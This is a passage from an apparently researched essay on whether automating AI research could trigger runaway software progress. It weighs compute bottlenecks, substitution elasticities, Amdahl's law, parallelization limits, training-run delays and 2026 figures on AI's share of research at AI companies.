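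Crossing this threshold would not cause a visible break in the pace of progress. Burtsev shows that a process that has only just begun to feed on itself may look like an ordinary speed-up at first. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold if a company keeps adding people and chips.

In the two worked cases, software would be about 13 times as efficient after a year if r were 1.4, and about five times as efficient if r were 0.7. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, it would be about six times as efficient. All three figures are well within Epoch AI's range for current progress, so outsiders could not tell from a single year's estimate which one was happening.

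Outsiders may not have up-to-date models to measure, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing. Suppose a company on the accelerating curve releases one model after 12 months and another after 18. In those six months, its software becomes almost 150 times as efficient, which would have taken 32 months at the old pace. The company's researchers would see seven doublings, each somewhat quicker than the last, but customers would see only the two models, and many would probably call the difference a jump.

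## The case for a limited speed-up: experiments need computing power

A company that automates its research gains a vast number of researchers but no extra chips. The new researchers can propose many training methods, but they usually have to train a model to find out whether a method works. Sceptics about runaway acceleration think this limits what automation can achieve. Automated researchers would choose better experiments and waste fewer, so progress would speed up for a while. Once they were learning as much as possible from every experiment, they could only go faster by running more experiments, which would take more compute. Ideas also get harder to find, so with a fixed stock of chips progress would eventually slow down.

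Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, but automation could multiply a company's research workforce thousands of times over.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when a farmer with too few tractors ploughs with extra workers and horses. They are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, which is why a bus company with one bus gains nothing by hiring a tenth driver. In AI research, labour and compute are substitutes if careful thought can replace experiments, and complements if every idea needs a test, however clever the researcher.

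Economists often describe cases in between with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

For AI research, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and Y is the research output they produce. The weight α is how much compute matters relative to labour, and a value of 0.5 weights them equally. The substitution parameter ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, output is a weighted average of the two, so labour can replace compute completely. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = K^α × L^(1−α), in which extra labour always raises output, but by less and less. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and output can't rise above a ceiling while compute is fixed.

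Tom Davidson applied the formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose compute, labour and output all start at 1, the weights are equal and ρ is −0.2. If labour rises tenfold while compute stays at 1, L^ρ falls to about 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives output of about 2.8. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches 0 and output approaches 0.5 to the power −5, or 32.

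The table below shows how much research output rises for other values of ρ when compute stays the same.

| Increase in labour | Output, ρ = −0.4 | Output, ρ = −0.2 | Output, Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | Output, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

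The columns are close together for a tenfold increase in labour but very far apart for a millionfold one, so a company whose labour had grown tenfold could hardly tell which column applied to it.

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to a maximum of between twofold and a hundredfold. An Epoch AI essay that Davidson was answering used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make software progress only about six times faster.

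### One extraordinary year

The ceiling limits the speed of progress, not how capable AI can eventually become. Even a limited speed-up could include a year that felt like an explosion. In the earlier example of a tenfold increase in effort, one unit of effort added one unit of software efficiency a year. If automation immediately took effort to the 32-fold ceiling, efficiency would rise from 1 to 33 in the first year, which is about five doublings. The first doubling would take eleven days. In the second year, efficiency would rise from 33 to 65, slightly less than one doubling, and in the third it would rise by only about half.

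Buying more chips would raise the ceiling on research effort. In the CES formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so if a company with unlimited AI labour increased its compute 3.3-fold a year, its research effort could grow at about the same rate. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's research effort was already growing at close to that rate. After the initial burst, software progress would return to roughly its present percentage rate, or less if shortages of electricity or money slowed chip purchases.

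A shortage of compute also weakens the feedback loop long before output reaches the ceiling. With equal weights, 1% more labour at the start raises output by only 0.5%, which halves r, the returns to research effort. An r of 1.4 without the shortage becomes 0.7, which is too low to sustain acceleration. If ρ is −0.2, then once labour has grown a thousandfold, 1% more labour raises output by just 0.2%, and r falls below 0.3. This calculation assumes that better software provides more AI researchers but not more experiments, which Davidson rejects.

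### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to settle the matter by measuring how easily AI companies replace labour with compute. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Google DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024.

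Over those years researchers' pay rose and calculations became much cheaper. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. It is related to ρ by σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Researchers and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

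Their baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes. They then tried a model in which experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. This version uses research compute divided by the compute for a frontier training run, which is roughly how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

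A hypothetical company shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose its research compute and its largest training run both grew a hundredfold while the price of a calculation fell by 90%, so its compute bill rose tenfold. Suppose also that pay per employee doubled and the total salary bill rose fivefold. Compute would then take up a larger share of the company's budget than before.

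In the baseline model, compute became cheaper and the company spent a larger share of its money on it, as a buyer does when one thing can replace another. But a near-frontier experiment now needs a hundred times as many calculations, each at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. In the frontier-experiments model, experiments became more expensive relative to staff and the company still spent a larger share of its money on them, as a buyer does with something it can't replace.

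Which description is right depends on whether results from small experiments hold for very large models, and the data can't show that. If they do hold, cheap calculations provide more experiments. Otherwise, better software doesn't help either, because it makes the experiments and the frontier training run more efficient in the same proportion, so the company can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

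Whether software alone could cause a runaway acceleration depends largely on which model is right. If labour and compute are substitutes, the usual condition applies, and r must exceed 1. If they are complements, a lasting acceleration requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then run away even with a fixed number of human researchers.

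Whitfill and Wu's figures for research compute are also very rough. They had a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, when they needed to measure that number for the frontier-experiments model. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

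Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with DeepMind alone, without 2024, and with only the years from 2020 onwards, and the two models' results still differed in the same way. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline σ fell to 0.89, just below 1, in the range for complements. They also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the findings inconclusive. The findings rest on fewer than thirty observations, all from before AI did much of the research, so they are a weak guide to a company with millions of AI researchers.

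### Improvements that small experiments understate

The history of AI software contains better evidence that scale matters. As the first section described, Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations on small models and could explain only a small part of the progress measured between 2012 and 2023. They then estimated how much the same innovations would improve efficiency in large training runs, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023. For a training run of 10^16 operations, about a million times smaller, the gain might be only twentyfold.

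The transformer accounts for most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with an early version of the transformer made large training runs of 2023 about 350 times as efficient. Using more training data relative to model size contributed a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and all the other improvements they counted contributed a combined factor of 2.6.

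If future breakthroughs show their benefits only in large models, a company could have millions of AI researchers testing ideas on small models and still miss the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of a method that makes small models worse and large ones better. Sholto Douglas has described the opposite problem, in which ideas that improve small models harm larger ones. Companies therefore test promising changes on models of several sizes, and the largest tests take a great deal of compute.

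Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text. As training runs get bigger, its advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays about twofold. Anyone using the LSTM as the baseline would record rapid progress as long as training runs kept growing, even if nobody had invented anything new.

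These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained for the comparison had 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards, and the study does not cover later advances in reinforcement learning or in tools for AI agents. The transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM even at the lowest level of performance in the comparison, so a small experiment would have shown that it was better, though not how much better. The history therefore supports the claim that companies need large training runs to get the full benefit of an idea, but it is weaker evidence that they need them to discover the idea.

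### Why the ceiling might be high

Davidson thinks the ceiling for AI research is probably above thirty, which corresponds to a ρ between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that economists' estimates come from businesses in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase applies the formula far outside the range in which it has been tested. Another reason is that AI researchers could do things that factory workers cannot, such as stopping unpromising experiments early, improving every part of the software and learning from smaller tests.

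The usual estimates account for more workers but not for smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median guess was six times faster. That is slightly above the ceiling implied by the manufacturing estimate, and it assumes only that everyone reaches a standard some researchers already meet. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, the ceiling for superhuman researchers must be considerably higher than six times.

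Production methods also change when one input becomes plentiful. Most industries take years to reorganise work around a new supply of labour, which may be why long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks to reorganise. They could also concentrate on improvements that take little compute, such as better tools for existing models. The bottleneck holds only if it blocks every important way of improving AI, including those that companies don't use now.

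Davidson's most important objection is that researchers need experiments, not compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then both double, so output doubles too, and the feedback loop recovers its full strength. This argument fails if only near-frontier experiments count. But Forethought notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without an obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress.

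That is a good argument against perfect complements, under which fewer experiments should have slowed progress no matter how many people joined the field. It is a weaker argument against a milder bottleneck, because the research workforce grew rapidly over the same period. Larger training runs may also have hidden a slowdown, if Gundlach and colleagues are right about how much measured progress comes from scale.

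A company that can't run enough experiments near the size of its next model could plan a smaller model. If it trained that model with a thousandth of the compute available, it could run a thousand times as many experiments at nearly full size. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year. At that rate, three years' worth of software progress would make up for the smaller training run. If abundant AI labour produced that progress in a few months, the company would benefit from choosing the smaller model. However, small models lack some abilities. Researchers could hardly have learned to train models that reason through hard problems by experimenting on GPT-2, which was too weak to reason at all.

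Getting better at predicting large models' results from small experiments would also help. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth the size of a frontier one, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model, a fixed advantage of this sort would not remove the bottleneck, but the bottleneck would weaken if AI researchers kept improving at these predictions.

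### Three companies with the same compute

The effect of extra labour is easier to imagine in reverse. Suppose an ordinary AI company has 4,000 researchers, 10 million chips and one year to improve its software. A slow company has 800 researchers of average quality for the industry and only a week, but its 500 million chips give it about the same total compute. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less, because its researchers would barely have time to look at one set of results before planning the next.

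An automated company, by contrast, has more labour than the ordinary one. Its 200,000 researchers are all as good as the hundred best in the world, and they have 50 years to work but only 200,000 chips. This is roughly how a calendar year would seem to AI researchers who think fifty times as fast as people. If the slow company loses so much by having less labour, the automated company should gain a great deal by having more, unless today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops being useful.

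Under the formula, this does not follow automatically. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, a company with a thousandth of the labour produces about a hundredth of the output, but a company with a thousand times the labour produces only ten times as much. Cutting labour can therefore reduce output by a much larger factor than adding labour raises it, even if today's companies are not at any special point.

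Intuition may also exaggerate the slow company's troubles. AI companies have organised their work around the present mix of people and chips, so one that suddenly had 625,000 chips for each researcher would not know how to use them. But a company that had always been short of people would have automated its testing years ago. The automated company might have the opposite problem at first, with far more researchers than its methods could use.

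Defenders of the thought experiment reply that the mix of labour and compute has already changed enormously. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten-millionfold between 2012 and 2025, and both inputs stayed useful throughout. But the number of near-frontier experiments that this compute could run grew far less, because each one came to need more compute. The disagreement therefore depends on whether we measure total compute or near-frontier experiments, the same choice that separated Whitfill and Wu's two results.

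### How strong the loop would have to be

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI but doubts that the effect is strong enough to cause runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive gains on AI measures have sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. Better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing, much as the chip industry needed ever more researchers to keep up with Moore's law. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he also doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

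Naam's estimate draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own rough calculation puts the loop much closer to the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. To reach it, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and think it has been rising. On those numbers, less than a doubling of the loop's strength would bring it to the threshold. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold for now, but they differ greatly on how soon it could get there. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

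In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the odds of a loop in which AI uses a fixed pool of compute and data more and more efficiently, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought this maybe 10–20% likely over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

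The sceptics' odds are not far from those of some people on the other side. Davidson, who argues for a high ceiling, gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He gave no date by which this would happen, so his figure is not directly comparable with Erdil's, but both take the compute bottleneck seriously without treating it as decisive. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham take a similar position in a research note for METR (2026). They do not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

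### Growth through the wider economy

Despite his doubts about a software loop, Erdil expects AI to have a significant effect. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, he and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not research. Research jobs require a wide range of abilities, so an AI that could do all of them should be able to do many other jobs too, and far more people work in those other jobs.

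Economic growth could eventually loosen the compute bottleneck. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of the wider economy, more capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips, which companies use for training and experiments. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if software improvements alone could not, but it would be slower, partly because other industries have to adopt AI before it can raise their output.

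Adoption has been slow so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. If AI companies had to wait for the rest of the economy to pay for their chips, a takeoff would probably take many years.

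Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and investors have funded most of their spending. A company can therefore buy far more computing power for experiments while AI still has little effect on national output. Computing power still limits how many experiments it can run, but that limit can keep rising as long as investors keep paying and manufacturers can supply the chips.

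## Unautomated tasks, sequential work and training time

Even with unlimited chips for experiments, a company with millions of automated researchers would still face delays. People might have to do some of the work, some steps can't begin until others have finished, and a new model takes weeks or months to train. Any of these delays could make takeoff gradual, but the company may be able to shorten or avoid them.

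### The last tenth of the work

If AI does 90% of a research project instantly, the rest still takes a tenth of the original time, so the project finishes at most ten times as fast. If AI does its part a hundred times as fast as people, the project finishes about nine times as fast.

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work goes S times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

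1 / (1 − f + f/S)

which approaches 1/(1 − f) as S grows without limit. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the formula to science. If AI did 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole would go only about 65% faster.

The formula is correct for a fixed project, but a company can change the project. If people still have to choose which experiments to run, AI can first investigate every candidate more thoroughly, so people need to approve fewer. The economist Benjamin Jones therefore includes the strength of bottlenecks in his model of research, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) uses these three quantities to estimate how much AI could speed up fields from cancer treatment to software design.

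The share of work that needs people can also shrink, so whether unautomated tasks keep takeoff gradual depends on how quickly AI automates them.

### Why a runaway needs two kinds of progress

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, modelled this race in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the AI's output per unit of compute on those tasks. Writing better code with the same compute is a gain in efficiency, while doing a task that previously needed a person is a gain in capability.

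Tadepalli uses the CES formula from the last section, but applies it to tasks. When AI labour is abundant, the most research a company can do, compared with what its people could do alone, is

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If σ is 0, tasks have to be done in fixed proportions and the formula reduces to Amdahl's limit. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which gives much higher limits.

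| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum research output, σ = 0 | Maximum research output, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

Nobody has measured σ for AI research. The value of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's GATE model of the whole economy, and Tadepalli's range is 0 to 0.83. But the table shows that the tenfold limit depends on a strict assumption about how tasks combine.

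To get near these limits, a company also needs enough AI labour. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more, AI can multiply its total labour by ten, so in this model research output can rise at most tenfold. Output reaches that maximum when AI can do 90% of the tasks. Raising the share to 99% doesn't increase output further, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. If AI became more efficient but never learned the last 10% of tasks, the limit in the table would cap output instead.

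A runaway acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of research. It does not need full automation. In Tadepalli's model, there are always some tasks that AI can't do, but progress can keep accelerating if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimated a return for each kind of progress, comparable to r, the returns to research effort. Both returns have to exceed 1. For efficiency, he combined several estimates and found that the compute software needed to do the same work fell about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency return is the ratio of these two growth rates in logarithms, or 1.07.

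Tadepalli measured capability by METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He assumed that AI research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as METR's 96 test tasks. On that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people, and the capability return is 3.45.

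The 60% may be too high. People could attempt METR's tasks under timed conditions, whereas some research questions take months to answer and have no clear finishing point. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining work.

Tadepalli then simulated 200,000 cases, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from its plausible range. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the other 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a runaway, because the ranges are meant to cover the published evidence, which is weak.

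The rate of efficiency progress has the most influence on whether a case runs away. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, while learning the other five quantities together would remove 24%. None of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ran away, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ widely. One, based on the falling price of answering science questions to the same standard, implies that software becomes 3.2 times as efficient each year. Another, which counts only the innovations that help small models as much as large ones, implies a gain of about 9% a year.

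On these figures, a company is more likely to run short of AI labour than to be held up by tasks only people can do. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which makes a runaway look easier than it may be. It also treats scientific judgement better than any person's as only a gain in efficiency, which may make a runaway look harder than it is.

### Better chips as well as better software

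If software progress can't sustain an acceleration alone, software and hardware progress together might. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better algorithms help engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. The extra economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

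In their simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output goes to infinity within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists, adds that if AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for runaway growth and 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes several times as much as automating one in ordinary production, because chip research has historically run into diminishing returns more slowly than other research.

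Thirteen per cent is a very low threshold, and AI could arguably have reached it already in some office jobs. The result depends on the Cobb-Douglas formula from the last section, in which the tasks left to people never impose a ceiling. The economists do not think the real economy works like this. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker contributes less than the one before, and growth fades unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. They show that fast enough automation can offset the bottlenecks and keep a runaway possible. Tadepalli's capability condition is much the same idea applied to AI research.

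Even after the feedback loops cross the threshold for runaway growth, that growth may take many decades if they are only just strong enough. Hardware loops also have longer delays than software loops. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks software as having the shortest delay, because it requires only a new model. Chip design comes next, because existing factories can make the better chips, and chip production comes last because it requires new factories.

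An acceleration that depended on chip factories could sustain itself and still be gradual. Governments and rival companies could see the factories being built and would have years to respond. Six years is very little time for an economy to change, but it is much longer than the 17 months in the earlier example of a software-only runaway.

### Growth spurts

AI can speed up one part of AI development until further improvements to that part make little difference. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Suppose a company uses 50 units of compute to generate practice problems for a model and another 50 to train the model on them. If AI researchers make generating the problems ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and if they make it a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 50.5. The total can't fall below 50 units unless they also improve the training.

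A spurt may also end because an improvement has a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Some algorithms, though, have improved a thousandfold and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers need few resources to check results, such as making an existing model run faster. They expect it to help less with designing new kinds of network, which take many resources to test. Early automation might therefore bring rapid gains in the easiest areas, followed by a slowdown.

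During the spurt, progress could look exactly like the start of runaway acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues show that the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration can hold for a while and then fail. Ord similarly argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out growth towards infinity, because that depends on how the process behaves later.

Fast growth can continue after a spurt ends. By the time AI has used up the gains from making models cheaper to run, it may have become good enough to design better networks. A series of overlapping spurts could produce a smooth acceleration. For takeoff to stay limited, some important part of AI development would have to remain unautomated long after the others had been automated.

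### Research skill without broader ability

AI could also become extremely good at AI research without improving as quickly at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that produce economic value. The software loop depends only on the narrow ones. A company's algorithms might therefore improve faster and faster while its models improve only slowly at running a business or caring for patients.

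This could happen if companies lacked data for those other skills. It's easy to check whether an algorithm trains a model with less compute, so an AI researcher can learn from thousands of trials. A hospital manager may not find out for years whether a reorganisation worked, and even then many other things will have affected the result. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and programming too, since their results are also easy to check.

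If AI kept improving much faster at work with checkable results than at open-ended work, takeoff could be gradual even with a very fast software loop, because AI might take years to surpass people across most intellectual work.

Ord gives a technical reason for such a gap. Much of AI's recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and performance might level off where answers can't be checked. He also points out that METR's time horizon could go to infinity without AI becoming as intelligent as a person. An infinite time horizon would mean only that AI could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, however long they were.

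AI research also includes open-ended tasks, such as deciding which line of work will matter in two years. If AI stayed weak at these tasks, that would slow the software loop as well as the rest of the economy. If AI became good at them, it would be harder to argue that its skill was narrow, because choosing a research programme is much like choosing a business strategy.

AI research itself might also close the gap. Automated researchers could look for ways to learn from fewer examples or from vague feedback, and success would improve AI's performance on many open-ended tasks at once. Before then, rapid progress in narrow skills could still be dangerous, because an AI could find weaknesses in a hospital's computer systems without being able to manage the hospital well.

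### Work that cannot be divided

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the usual growth models are wrong to assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

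Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds *parallelization technology* to the standard model. This is anything that helps a project use more researchers at once, such as an accurate simulator that lets many engineers test changes to a factory at the same time. Anthropic's agent teams, in which AI agents coordinate their work on one project, are another example. The amount of useful research is limited by researchers or parallelization technology, whichever is scarcer.

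The earlier accelerating example, where r is 1.4, shows the effect. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the useful workforce has to grow by only about 65% to keep progress at a steady percentage rate. If coordination improves enough to use all the new researchers, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If it improves only enough to increase the useful workforce by 80%, each doubling takes 88% as long, so progress still accelerates but more slowly. If the useful workforce grows by less than about 65%, progress slows down.

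We can't infer from past growth rates how quickly coordination will improve. Trammell thinks projects have usually been short of researchers rather than ways to organise them, so the historical estimates of r come from a period when coordination was rarely a constraint. It could become an important one when a company has millions of AI researchers.

AI research has two obvious limits of this kind. First, some calculations in an experiment have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips can run more experiments at once, but each experiment finishes sooner only if the chips are faster or the method changes. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating work, since a million agents pursuing the same idea achieve little more than a few would. They also have to learn from one another's results and fit their discoveries together.

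AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew, and it can read another agent's code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers a project can use. After that, raising the number further would take research.

A company could also get more from its AI researchers without adding more of them, if they became more intelligent, developed better judgement about which experiments to run, or varied more in how they think. Copies of one model tend to share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies may eventually be able to train teams of AIs that differ more in how they think than people do.

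Trammell still expects automated research to lead to an explosion in technology. His argument weakens forecasts of when this will happen more than the case that it will. It also weakens the comparison between twenty million AI researchers and a few thousand human ones, because a company may at first have no productive use for most of the AI researchers.

### Waiting for the next model

Ord calls the time it takes to find an improvement and put it to use the *generation time*, by analogy with the time between a parent's birth and a child's. It can be seconds for an AI that rewrites the tools around itself, months for a better way of training models, and decades for a new generation of chip-making machines.

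Suppose, as before, that AI does all the research and r is 1.4, but that improvements take effect only when a new model arrives, which happens every three months. Between models, the AI researchers keep working at the same level. The table compares this with the earlier calculation, in which every improvement helped immediately.

| Months since full automation | Software efficiency, no delay | Software efficiency, new model every three months |
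|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.1 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | Past infinity | 106 |
| 30 | Past infinity | 1,900 |

The delay adds a year to the time needed to make software 1,900 times as efficient, but progress still accelerates. The first new model is 1.4 times as efficient as its predecessor, while the tenth is five times as efficient as the ninth.

Capability can't become infinite in a finite time if every round of improvement takes some minimum time. Ord proves that even shrinking rounds are not enough unless they shrink quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into the time available. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly. Their total length grows without limit, so capability would never become infinite, no matter how much each round achieved. But if the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one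 before, they would all fit into two years, and even small gains could add up to infinity.

A training run can be shorter than the three months in the table. If a company wants the best possible model by a certain date, starting earlier leaves more time for training but commits the company to older methods. If software efficiency doubles every d months and the company can't change its methods during the run, the best length for the run is about 1.44d months. This is about six and a half months when efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, and about six weeks when it doubles every month.

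Faster progress therefore gives companies a reason to shorten their training runs. If efficiency doubles every month, a company can wait one month for better software and then train for six weeks instead of three months. It uses half as much compute and gets an equally good model two weeks sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast by Emberson and Edelman that the training runs of leading models will probably stop getting longer by around 2027.

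Companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, by giving it better tools, training it further on particular skills or making it cheaper to run. Ord doubts that the quickest of these methods could sustain an acceleration on their own. For example, an AI that keeps redesigning its own tools would probably soon run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also improved. But such gains could keep research speeding up between major models.

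Slow training could make each new model a bigger step, even though it would delay the most capable models. If better tools and cheaper operation allowed software research to double efficiency every week during a three-month training run, the next model could use 13 doublings' worth of new methods at once. At one doubling every 4.5 months, the same progress would take almost five years. Ord warns that larger steps between models would give people less opportunity to learn from the problems of moderately powerful AI before much more powerful AI arrived.

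In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably would not start an intelligence explosion. He does not find this very reassuring. If automation made progress ten times as fast but never sped it up further, AI would still advance by ten years' worth of human research every year.

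## What AI research labour has bought so far inside AI companies

AI has probably multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers several times over, but in autumn 2026 the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. METR estimated the pace of progress after its staff spent eleven weeks inside the company. The gain in researchers' output is much less certain, because people and AI now do most of the work together and nobody can reliably separate their contributions.

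### AI-led research and AI spending

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI finished with high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The 26% excludes work that a researcher directs closely, even if AI writes all the code. If AI's 26% took no human time and the rest took as long as before, researchers would finish about 1.35 times as much work. A larger increase would have to come from faster work on the other 74%.

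The share grew by about five percentage points a month. At that pace it would pass half in January 2027 and reach 100% in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd with a slower start but a similar finish. Todd expects Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of the year. Extending the trend in a straight line is only a guess, since the tasks left until last are probably the hardest to automate.

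OpenAI's figures measure the resources that AI uses, and they are a poorer guide to how much work gets done. In addition to the 100-fold growth in the share of research compute going to internal coding, the company published a graph of its researchers' spending on AI. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, the graph shows that a researcher at the 90th percentile was spending $7,500 a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. If the graph uses customer prices, the real cost to OpenAI may be much lower; dprkay supposes it is a tenth of that amount.

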